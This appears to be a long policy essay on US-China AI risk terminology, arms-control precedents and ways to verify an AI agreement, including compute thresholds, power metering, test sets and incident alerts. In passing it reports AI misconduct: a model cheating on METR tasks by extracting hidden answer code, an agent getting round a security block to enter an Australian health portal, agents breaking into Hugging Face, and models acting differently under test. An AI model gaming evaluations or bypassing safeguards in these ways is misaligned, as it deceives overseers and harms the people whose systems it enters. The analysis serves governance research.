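English-speaking AI researchers usually distinguish safety (preventing harm from a system's own faults or behaviour) from security (protecting against attackers). Chinese has one common word for both, 安全 (ānquán), and its English translation varies even within the same institution.

| Chinese | Where Tsinghua uses it | Tsinghua's English |
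|---|---|---|
| 安全、可靠、可控 | The 2024 list, quoting China's 2022 paper on weapons | "secure, reliable, manageable" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | The December 2025 list, quoting TC260 | "safe, reliable, and controllable" |
| 人工智能安全 | Xiao Qian's essay of June 2026 | "AI safety" |
| 安全化 | The same essay | "securitisation" |
| 国际安全 | The name of the dialogue | "international security" |

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a change of emphasis. The usual Chinese translation, 人工智能安全研究所, fits both names equally well, so it doesn't show the change.

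An agreement could have the same problem. Suppose American officials offered to share *safety* tests but meant to keep their *security* arrangements private, such as how companies protect model weights. If the Chinese text used 安全 for both, it would not distinguish what was on offer from what was not. Chinese does have more specific terms, such as 网络安全 (wǎngluò ānquán), cybersecurity, which is TC260's field. But the drafters would have to notice the problem first, and it would be simpler to name the harm in both languages, for example "theft of model weights".

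可控 (kěkòng), "controllable", is harder because the teams disagree about the idea as well as the word. The Chinese team writes that controllability is "also known as 'human control'" and requires that people be able to direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene in, suspend or terminate what an AI system does, and that a human bear final responsibility. The American team defines it as the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" a system's decision-making and output. It puts the ability to switch a system off under a separate term, "governability".

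Many current models produce answers by a process that nobody can fully follow, although their operators can watch them and shut them down. Such a model would probably count as controllable in the Chinese sense, if someone is accountable for it. The American team would consider it governable, but a strict reader could deny that it was controllable. Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control may therefore require less understanding of the technology, and more personal responsibility, than an American would assume.

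Translation can weaken even a requirement for human control. The Chinese definition of an acceptable autonomous weapon requires that humans can suspend its operation at any time. Tsinghua's English translation says "allow human intervention at any time", which a system might satisfy by only letting an operator change its route.

### Catastrophe and loss of control

The teams turned to AI risk terms in Munich in February 2025. They proposed 20 terms, and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American additions include strategic stability, escalation and dual-use technology.

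The Americans also define catastrophic risk numerically, as the risk of an event that would "permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population" or make half its infrastructure or habitable land unusable. One fifth of the population is nearly 70 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China. California's SB 53 also uses "catastrophic risk", but sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. For the United States, the numbers of people in the two definitions differ by a factor of more than a million, even though both definitions use the same English term.

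The third exchange covered a single term, 失控 (shīkòng), "loss of control". Li Qiang of China University of Political Science and Law wrote the Chinese entry, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he proposed that the term means either that the system fails to operate according to the goals humans intended or that humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

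The American entry, added in January 2026, covers only the second case, in which people cannot direct or oversee a system. It lists deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes. A customer-service bot that keeps giving the wrong refunds has failed to meet its intended goal, so on a literal reading it is 失控. Americans would be unlikely to report it as a loss of control, because its owner can easily switch it off.

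失控 also covers what people do with AI. Li includes TC260's category of lost control over weapons knowledge, in which terrorists learn how to build weapons from an AI that does what they ask. Americans would call this misuse or proliferation. If the two governments agreed to warn each other about loss of control, Beijing might expect warnings about these cases too.

The English version of that passage warns of what may happen "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning of the Chinese, "if people cannot manage this effectively". The intended meaning is clear, but a similar error in a treaty could cause months of delay.

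Li also borrows two tests that lawyers use in international law to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions, in addition to funding, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li suggests applying these tests to AI systems instead of armed groups. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had built, equipped and organised the agents but had not ordered the break-in, so it would have had something like overall control of the agents but not effective control of the attack. Neither government has adopted the idea, but it would let them state which kind of control they expect from a developer.

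### Earlier word lists

In 2008 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms-control scientists published matching English and Chinese expressions for about a thousand nuclear terms. Their unofficial work was meant to help negotiators avoid misunderstandings. Fixed pairs like these would help with 可控, which Tsinghua has translated as both "manageable" and "controllable". They help less when the concepts differ. The standard Chinese translation of "deterrence" is 威慑 (wēishè), but Chinese military writers also use the word for forcing an opponent to do something, which Western strategists call compellence.

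The glossary of the five recognised nuclear powers was an official project, and China led the working group. The five governments presented 227 terms, in English, Chinese, French and Russian, at the 2015 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Xiao cited the glossary as the precedent that encouraged the AI teams, but she dated it to 2022, after ten years of difficult talks, and may have been thinking of the five powers' later work on it. Much of the 2015 text was technical, and countries without nuclear weapons, which had hoped for disarmament, were mostly unimpressed.

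The EastWest Institute, an American think tank, instead worked with experts from Moscow State University to publish a single agreed definition for each of 20 cyber terms in 2011, and added 20 more in 2014. Their hardest problem was what to call the subject. The Americans used "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of networks and data, while the Russians preferred "information security", which also covers the effects of content on a society. The first list defined the "cyber" terms and left the wider concept for later. Neither government seems to have adopted the definitions, and Russia continued to promote "information security" at the United Nations.

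That history supports Brookings and Tsinghua's choice of parallel lists. The Russian and American experts agreed on common definitions partly by postponing the concept on which their governments differed most. Parallel lists show such a difference, though someone else still has to resolve it.

### What the lists can and cannot do

The term "strategic stability" shows how little influence experts' definitions have on officials. In March 2025 the American team of experts defined it as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force. In May 2026 the White House announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" with China, based on "fairness and reciprocity". That wording shows no sign of the experts' definition and sounds more like trade policy than military restraint. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*,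 Liu compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they did not mean the same thing by the term.

Officials may also have reasons to keep a term vague. Dong Ting argued in September 2025 that defining AI risk had become a contest in which countries and companies promote definitions that suit them. She thinks this is a necessary part of learning about an uncertain technology. That seems a little optimistic when a definition determines whose products a rule restricts, but it fairly describes her own project, whose members learned more from comparing definitions than they would have from agreeing on a compromise.

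A glossary is most useful before negotiations begin, when drafters can use it to spot problem words such as 自动 and 安全. They still have to choose which meaning to use, and a glossary won't reveal every difference, because two people may accept the same definition and apply it differently. The dialogue already has a way to look for those cases. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote crisis scenarios for it in which the players couldn't tell which country was which, and she found that the games showed where the teams disagreed or misread each other.

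The teams could do the same with their definitions. Each team would separately classify the same twenty cases in its own language. These could include an air-defence gun that follows fixed rules, a model that learns from its own answers, and a chatbot that explains a textbook reaction. Where the answers differed, the teams would know which words to fix. The results would also reveal questions that officials had avoided by using vague wording, so publishing them might be harder than running the exercise.

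## How can a definition be turned into something both sides can check?

If American and Chinese experts sorted the same twenty cases the same way, they would know that they understood a word alike. Their governments still couldn't tell whether the other side was keeping a promise that used the word. To check that, the governments would also have to agree on what an outsider can observe, how to measure it, which result counts as a breach and what happens when the result is unclear.

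American and Soviet negotiators took all of these steps for bombers in their second strategic arms treaty, SALT II. The entries below come from its text, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979).

| Step | Heavy bombers in SALT II |
|---|---|
| Definition | Four named types, and any future type that can do the same mission at least as well |
| Observable sign | "Functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform the mission |
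| Measurement | National technical means, chiefly satellites |
| Decision rule | Every aircraft of a listed type counts as a heavy bomber unless it has such differences |
| Doubtful cases | A standing commission of the two governments discusses them one by one |

The Soviet Union had 31 bombers of a listed type that it used as tankers. It agreed to alter them within six months of the treaty's entry into force, so that satellites could see they were unable to do a bomber's job. A promise to use them only as tankers would not have been enough. (SALT II never formally entered into force, but both governments largely kept to its limits for several years.)

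The same steps could apply to the three words in an AI agreement, using the wordings suggested earlier for training runs, weapons and agents.

| Step | Self-improvement | Help with a weapon | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A large training run that no named person has approved | A model that doubles novices' success, or lets trained teams match specialists | An action that no human specifically approved, outside limits set beforehand |
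| Observable sign | Thousands of chips working in step for weeks | Scores of the model, and of people using it | Orders, approvals, refusals and interventions, with their times |
| Measurement | Power and network readings, compared with declared runs | An agreed test set, then a controlled trial | A sample of logs, compared with what the system did |
| Decision rule | A run with no earlier approval is a breach | A result above the agreed figure triggers the duties | An action outside the limits is a breach |
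| Doubtful cases | Rerun part of the training and question the approver | Repeat the test with new questions | Show the full log to a few cleared inspectors |

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, while no method of finding harmful behaviour in an AI system would convince the whole field. This is a real obstacle to checking definitions based on what a model can do. It is less of a problem for definitions based on hardware, because inspectors can measure the power that chips draw and see the buildings they fill. Negotiators will therefore find it easier to write a checkable definition of self-improvement, which they can tie to hardware, than of help or autonomy.

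### Counting what can be seen

A missile's nose cone hides how many warheads are inside, so SALT II used a counting rule. Once a missile type had flown a test with two or more independently aimed reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere), every missile of that type counted as carrying several, even if the type had also flown with one. The treaty applied an even cruder rule to silos in two areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Some of these silos held single-warhead missiles but looked too much like the silos around them, so all of them counted as holding multiple-warhead missiles.

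Under START I, the 1991 treaty, each missile of a new type counts as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles it has carried in a flight test, according to the copy kept by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights group. Both sides must still agree on what counts as a test. By May 1979 the American Trident C-4 had released at most seven reentry vehicles in flight tests, so its SALT II figure was seven. Its designers intended it to carry eight, and counting simulated releases would have given eight.

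New START, which ran from 2011 to February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Under Article III of the *New START Treaty*, each reentry vehicle on a missile counted as one warhead, but each deployed heavy bomber also counted as only one, even though a bomber can carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, so an inspector who looked inside would usually have found none.

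The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" counting rule because it left room under the limit for either side to deploy more warheads on fast missiles. Fifty bombers would count as 50 warheads, although they could carry 800 to 1,000. The criticism is fair, but both governments knew the size of the error and could plan for it. A counting rule can be quite inaccurate and still be useful if both sides get the same answer when they apply it.

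### Counting rules for AI

Some of these rules have rough equivalents for AI. The most obvious one would treat any training run above a set amount of computation as a declared run that needs approval, whatever its purpose.

| Possible rule | Nuclear precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run above a set amount of computation counts as a declared run | Missile types tested with several warheads | Developers can stop just below the line or split a run, and better methods need less computation |
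| If a model gives dangerous help in one test, every product with the same weights counts as giving it | The same | A well-protected product counts as badly as an unprotected one, and developers have a reason not to test |
| Once a data centre has hosted a declared run, all its chips count as training chips | Derazhnya and Pervomaysk | It overcounts centres that mostly answer customers' questions |
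| A weapon type that has once fired without approval in a test counts as autonomous | Missile types tested with several warheads | Nobody outside sees a simulated test, and a software update can change an old weapon overnight |
| All the experiments that lead up to one large run count as part of that run | New START's bombers | A company could do years of research under a single approval |

The missile rule worked because a flight test was hard to hide. Most AI testing happens indoors on ordinary computers, so rules about AI tests would depend on honest reporting much more than the treaties did.

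Developers measure training computation in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. A common approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, four name a level above which training would be illegal. The levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest proposal would forbid this model, while two of the others wouldn't even require a licence for it.

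A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve, because developers can reach the same ability with less computation. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold, and smaller runs fit into buildings that are harder to find. The rule would also miss research entirely. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

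### Approval records and training runs

For self-improvement, a government could check whether the approval record for each declared run is dated before the run started. Scher suggests having developers register their research plans in advance. A developer that skipped registration could not then claim it had made an honest mistake. He also proposes full-time auditors inside the main companies, and notes that US regulators have kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies would more easily accept a duty to hand over records on request, but this gives weaker evidence than full-time auditors would.

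Records don't reveal a run that nobody declared, so researchers have been looking for physical signs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warned that power readings alone couldn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had published a false-alarm rate. Two studies have since supplied figures. In one, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip. They could tell training from inference (running a finished model to answer users) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their method requires an inspector's equipment right beside the chip.

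A meter on a whole building's power supply would be much less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that such a meter could catch at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the operator wasn't trying to hide them. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall at the same rate. But the data came from a computer model of a data centre, and other work with a similar cycle would also set off the meter.

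Even a perfect meter would show the other side only that a run was under way. The other side would still have to trust that the approver had read anything, and that AI systems had done only the share of the work stated in the record. To check what the run was, inspectors could pick a random stretch of the training, repeat it on computers they trust, and see whether the resulting weights match those the developer declared. They would need the developer's code, data and intermediate weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. The approval record is also sensitive, since it describes a company's next model months before release.

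### Test sets and trials

For "help", the evidence is the model's score on a test. Each government could write half of the questions and keep them secret until the day of the test, because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail. The examiners would also have to protect the questions because they are about weapons and could be useful to someone planning an attack. The developer, in turn, would have to keep its model's weights secret from the examiners.

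*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial solution called Confidential Computing. Each side loads its material in encrypted form, and only a program that both have inspected can read it. The chip runs that program and signs the result. If the only output is "pass" or "fail", very little information can leak. The UK AI Security Institute has tried versions of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy non-profit. Baker and colleagues still expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. A bare "fail" would also be hard to accept from a rival, since the developer couldn't see which answers had counted against it.

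Test scores also have sampling error. If a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so a threshold of 60% can't separate a model whose true rate is 57% from one whose true rate is 63%. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

The other side would have to trust that the tested model is the one customers use. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. A controlled trial with people, like the one with 153 novices, is slower. But it exposes fewer secrets if the tasks are harmless, and observers from both countries could watch it.

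National AI institutes have already done some joint testing. The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which several governments launched that November, has since run exercises in which members test the same model and compare methods. China was not a founding member. The governments involved in these tests were friendly and trying to learn from one another, and none was accused of anything.

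The exchange of testing practices that Bessent offered in November could start the same way. American and Chinese institutes could each test a model whose weights are already public, such as one of Alibaba's, without handing over secrets. If they got different scores for identical weights, they would know the difference came from their methods.

### Logs of approval and intervention

Outsiders can see less evidence of autonomy than of iteration or help. The victim of an intrusion has its own records of what happened, but the suspected party holds the record of the agent's limits, as in the Hugging Face attack, and could rewrite it.

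A cryptographic hash takes little computing and can reveal whether an operator has rewritten an agent's limits after an incident. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the file from the hash. Suppose an operator records an agent's limits in a file on Monday and sends only the hash to the other government. If the agent breaks into a foreign network on Thursday, the operator hands over the file and the other government recalculates the hash. A match shows that nobody has altered the limits since Monday. Scher mentions a similar signed ledger for developers' code.

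The hash doesn't prove that the record was true, or that the operator logged everything. An independent record of the data passing in and out of a cluster could serve as a check on omissions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to make one without a processor that both sides trust, although this method wouldn't find undeclared clusters. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a large model's inputs and outputs adds roughly 0.01% to the cost of processing them. Privacy is a much bigger problem than storage, because the records would include every customer's data.

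Armed forces could seal their logs in the same way, but they would be very reluctant to open them, because the entries would reveal intelligence sources and how fast a crew can react. The two sides might exchange totals instead, such as the number of recommendations officers refused, but neither could check the other's figures. Research on verification has focused on data centres, and nobody seems to have published a detailed scheme for inspecting a rival military's approvals.

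Observers could attend exercises, as they have long done under European arms-control arrangements, and watch a crew switch an air-defence gun into and out of automatic mode. They would learn how the crew used the gun that day, but would have to trust that its software would be the same in a war.

### One model, three time horizons

Two governments may agree on a word, a test and a threshold and still reach opposite verdicts if their scoring rules differ, because those rules are also part of the definition. METR (2026) gave an example in a 26 June post about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

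METR measures an AI model's time horizon. It records how long skilled people take over a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon of ten hours therefore means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours. The model itself may run for much less time or much more.

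GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally scores such attempts as failures, but it also published the results under other scoring rules.

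Suppose Washington and Beijing had agreed not to release any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, roughly a person's working week. The time horizon estimates are from METR.

| How the examiners score cheating | METR's estimate, with 95% interval | Breach if the estimate is above 40 hours | Breach only if the whole interval is above 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | No | No |
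| They leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Yes | No |
| As success | Over 270 hours (no interval given) | Yes | Unclear |

The verdict also depends on which side has the burden of proof. If the accuser must show a breach beyond reasonable doubt, the model probably passes both under METR's normal rule and when the examiners leave the cheating out. If the developer must show that the whole interval lies below 40 hours, it can't clearly do so under any of the three rules.

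Counting a cheating run as a success overstates the model's skill, because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the task. But counting it as a failure can understate the model's skill, since it might have solved the task honestly, and finding a hidden flaw is also a skill, quite a worrying one in an agent. METR usually counts cheating as a failure, which does little harm in research. In a treaty, that rule would reward misconduct, because a developer whose model cheated more would get a lower horizon and so could stay within the limit.

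METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Excluding attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, and METR thinks a result above 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. An agreement would therefore have to specify the tasks, the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts, how to treat cheating, and when to void a test because too many attempts were invalid.

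In the end METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. That judgment seems reasonable, but a Chinese official would have no particular reason to accept it. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the post, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

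### False alarms and missed breaches

Any test with a threshold will sometimes flag a party that has complied and sometimes miss one that hasn't. A less sensitive test produces fewer false accusations but misses more breaches. The example below uses invented numbers. Inspectors check 1,010 periods of computing in a year, and 10 of them contain a forbidden training run.

| | Sensitive alarm: catches 90%, false-alarm rate 5% | Cautious alarm: catches 70%, false-alarm rate 1% |
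|---|---|---|
| Breaches caught | 9 | 7 |
| Breaches missed | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms in 1,000 lawful periods | 50 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9 of 59 (15%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The sensitive alarm detects 90% of breaches, but 85% of its alarms are false because lawful activity is much more common than breaches. If the country fully complies with the agreement, every alarm is false. Its government would then face about 50 false accusations a year and might reasonably conclude that the other side was acting in bad faith.

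A further check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the alarm's. Suppose inspectors follow up all 59 alarms with a different method that is also 90% sensitive and has a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, about eight real breaches and two or three false alarms would remain. The two checks together would miss about two in ten breaches, slightly more than the alarm alone.

The same arithmetic applies to Kimpson and colleagues' power meter. Its 1% false-alarm rate is for each five minutes of readings. A day contains 288 such periods, so each site would produce almost three false alarms a day. Combining a whole day's readings reduces the rate to 0.1% for each run. At that setting, the method still caught at least 87% of simulated runs under the most effective disguise tested. If inspectors watched 300 sites every day, they would still get about 110 false alarms a year.

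### What is ready

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must establish that declared work is what the developer says it is, that it follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If they would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden sites, it would use a hidden site.

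For these tasks they propose six largely independent layers of checks.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Partly in use, but probably open to attack, and some chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted record data passing between chips | Needs new equipment and ways to analyse the data |
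| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | One-chip experiments and simulations in 2026 |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready, but skilled liars may get through |
| National intelligence | Each government uses its own agencies | In use, but hard for anyone else to confirm |

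The layers that depend on people are ready, but the technical ones mostly aren't. This puts the more open society at a disadvantage, because its secret projects are more likely to be reported. An American engineer who reports one can turn to journalists, courts and Congress, while a Chinese engineer would be taking a much greater risk. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which Beijing would surely regard as an invitation to defect. He also points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which since 2010 has paid over $2 billion to people who reported financial misconduct.

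Finding hidden data centres is the hardest of the four tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one a hundredth of that size fits in a shipping container. These limits rest on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that tried to conceal a site might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips' worth of computing. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work.

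Governments could practise verification on a smaller problem, chip export controls, and later use the methods that work in an AI agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking where exported chips end up, partly by timing how fast they reply to trusted computers at known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. China may object to this approach, since the American controls are largely aimed at it.

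Doubtful results will be common whatever the method, and Baker and colleagues list responses in rising order of severity. The inspecting side asks for an explanation, then looks more closely at one site or company, then uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it can demand that the suspect machines stop until the doubt is resolved. Partial penalties are also possible, so that a country can't escape punishment for a series of breaches that are each slightly uncertain.

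The easy steps at the start probably matter most. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other country may not refuse. No member has ever demanded one. One likely reason is that demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation, which a government won't make just because of an odd meter reading.

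## Who would write the definitions, and how would they be kept up to date?

A standing body that meets every few months could decide what a disputed word covers. Governments would also ask about odd meter readings more readily if such questions were a routine part of its meetings. The United States and China have a channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI between senior officials, but no joint body that writes definitions. Several organisations in each country already write their own definitions.

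### Bodies that could draft

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. Both are senior enough to get a definition approved, but neither runs a technical agency that could write one. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that they met to create a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI threats. In early October, Kevin Rudd of Asia Society said in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that he understood the channel was already running. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had named its staff or explained what would follow an alert.

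| Body | What it does | Contact with the other side |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models and makes voluntary testing agreements with companies | Assesses Chinese models, but its published mandate doesn't mention joint work with China |
| TC260 | Writes China's cybersecurity standards and AI safety guidance | Let a few American companies take part in drafting in 2016 |
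| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represents Chinese research institutes in AI safety talks abroad | Exists largely for foreign contact, but has no power to regulate |
| ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI | Writes voluntary international standards | American and Chinese standards bodies both vote |
| AI companies | Write and revise their own thresholds | Belong to separate American and Chinese industry groups |

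CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. CAISI's mandate, which the department published in June 2025, includes protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules. CAISI could therefore help write a definition with Chinese experts only if somebody senior told it to. It may not have a settled definition of its own, since NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the programme of a May event on AI incidents, begins with a session called "Sketching the Problem Space".

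TC260 has more experience writing such texts, and Chinese definitions may soon carry more legal weight. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Once that standard is final, Chinese negotiators will find it harder to accept different wording, so it would be better to compare drafts before then.

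The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutes launched in Paris in February 2025, looks like the natural partner for CAISI. But one of its members, the Beijing Academy of AI, has been on the US Entity List since March 2025, so Americans need a licence to send it controlled technology, though they may still discuss published research with it. The Commerce Department also exempts some technology that people share while writing international standards, because an earlier listing of Huawei had made American engineers afraid to attend standards meetings where Huawei was present.

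That exemption is one reason to work through ISO and IEC. But their standards typically take about three years to write and mainly cover civilian uses. They also need broad support from other countries, so the United States and China could agree on a definition and still lose the vote.

The companies know most about what their systems do. Before the September talks, Washington suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, as Reuters reported and Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recounts. The think tank considers this insufficient after the summer's incidents. Companies also have an interest in definitions that their products satisfy. They would be more useful supplying real cases and testing draft definitions against them than writing the definitions themselves.

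### Rival proposals

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, wants officials, companies and researchers in China and the US to share a set of risk terms. The terms would settle how much autonomy is dangerous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when rising risk should make developers slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share its core technology or adopt the other's industrial policy. The South China Morning Post reported the proposal on 30 September, and 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean article, summarises it.

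Liu doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between safe and dangerous while AI changes so quickly. He would replace abstract red lines with a system in which the response grows with the risk. But the levels in such a system need definitions too. If level 2 means that a developer informs its government and level 3 means that it stops training, the two governments must agree on what moves a model from 2 to 3. Levels help mainly because a mistake at the lower boundaries has milder consequences. A government will accept a doubtful definition more easily if meeting it requires a developer to report than if it requires the developer to stop training.

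The Center for American Progress proposes a definition that would carry a much heavier consequence. The proposal builds on a commentary in which China's state broadcaster asked for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. The think tank wants the two governments to define "genuine security threat" narrowly at first and widen the definition later. If such a threat arose, they would have to take steps to "pace the frontier", which means moderating the speed of AI development. The think tank admits that either side can always find a way to refuse a definition. That seems especially likely here, because each government would be defining the conditions under which it must slow its own companies.

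*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue whose first function would be to develop shared definitions. The two governments would also use it to exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and consult afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

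Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly want Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking". The maritime talks are an imperfect precedent, because China cancelled them in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A body that updates definitions can survive a missed meeting, but an incident channel has to work during such a dispute.

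Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller crisis mechanism on them later. She also proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly to compare incident reporting and risk classification. She describes an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities hold most of the knowledge while governments have the power to decide. To address it, she recommends more systematic contact between them. She would also like experts to meet in third countries, where they could disagree without putting future visas at risk.

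Xiao and Liu use the term "red lines" for partly different things, which makes them appear to disagree. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, uses it for the sensitive areas in which the two countries can't cooperate, and wants each side to recognise the other's red lines and stop enlarging its own. Liu uses it for limits on what AI may do. The two positions are compatible, but a negotiator who had read only the headlines could easily miss that.

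Brookings recommends a modest exchange of technical practice instead of any negotiation, and would exclude export controls and open-source policy. That would avoid a lot of trouble, but an alert channel needs at least one agreed term, because an officer has to know whether to send a message. The sensible starting point is probably Xiao's contact points and a definition of "incident", which wouldn't require either government to give up a technology.

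### What should trigger an alert?

In mid-November the researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how the American and Chinese governments would assure each other that an intrusion by AI agents into either country's sensitive infrastructure wasn't a deliberate attack (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). An alert is useful mainly because it can give that assurance before the other side retaliates.

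VOA asked three American specialists what the channel should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on events that badly hurt people or the economy, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She added that anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

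These answers cover different events. The table applies them to the Hugging Face attack and to two other incidents from 2026 that CCTV News describes. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data met a security block, found a way around it and entered a government health portal. In September, CNN reported that a chatbot used by an American military intelligence analyst had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the report.

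| Event | Triolo: unauthorised access | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Agent enters the Australian portal | No, because it is in a third country | Probably not | Only if the agent's task counts as research |
| Chatbot misreports a ship's cargo | No | No, because the officer caught it | No, because it happened during an operation |

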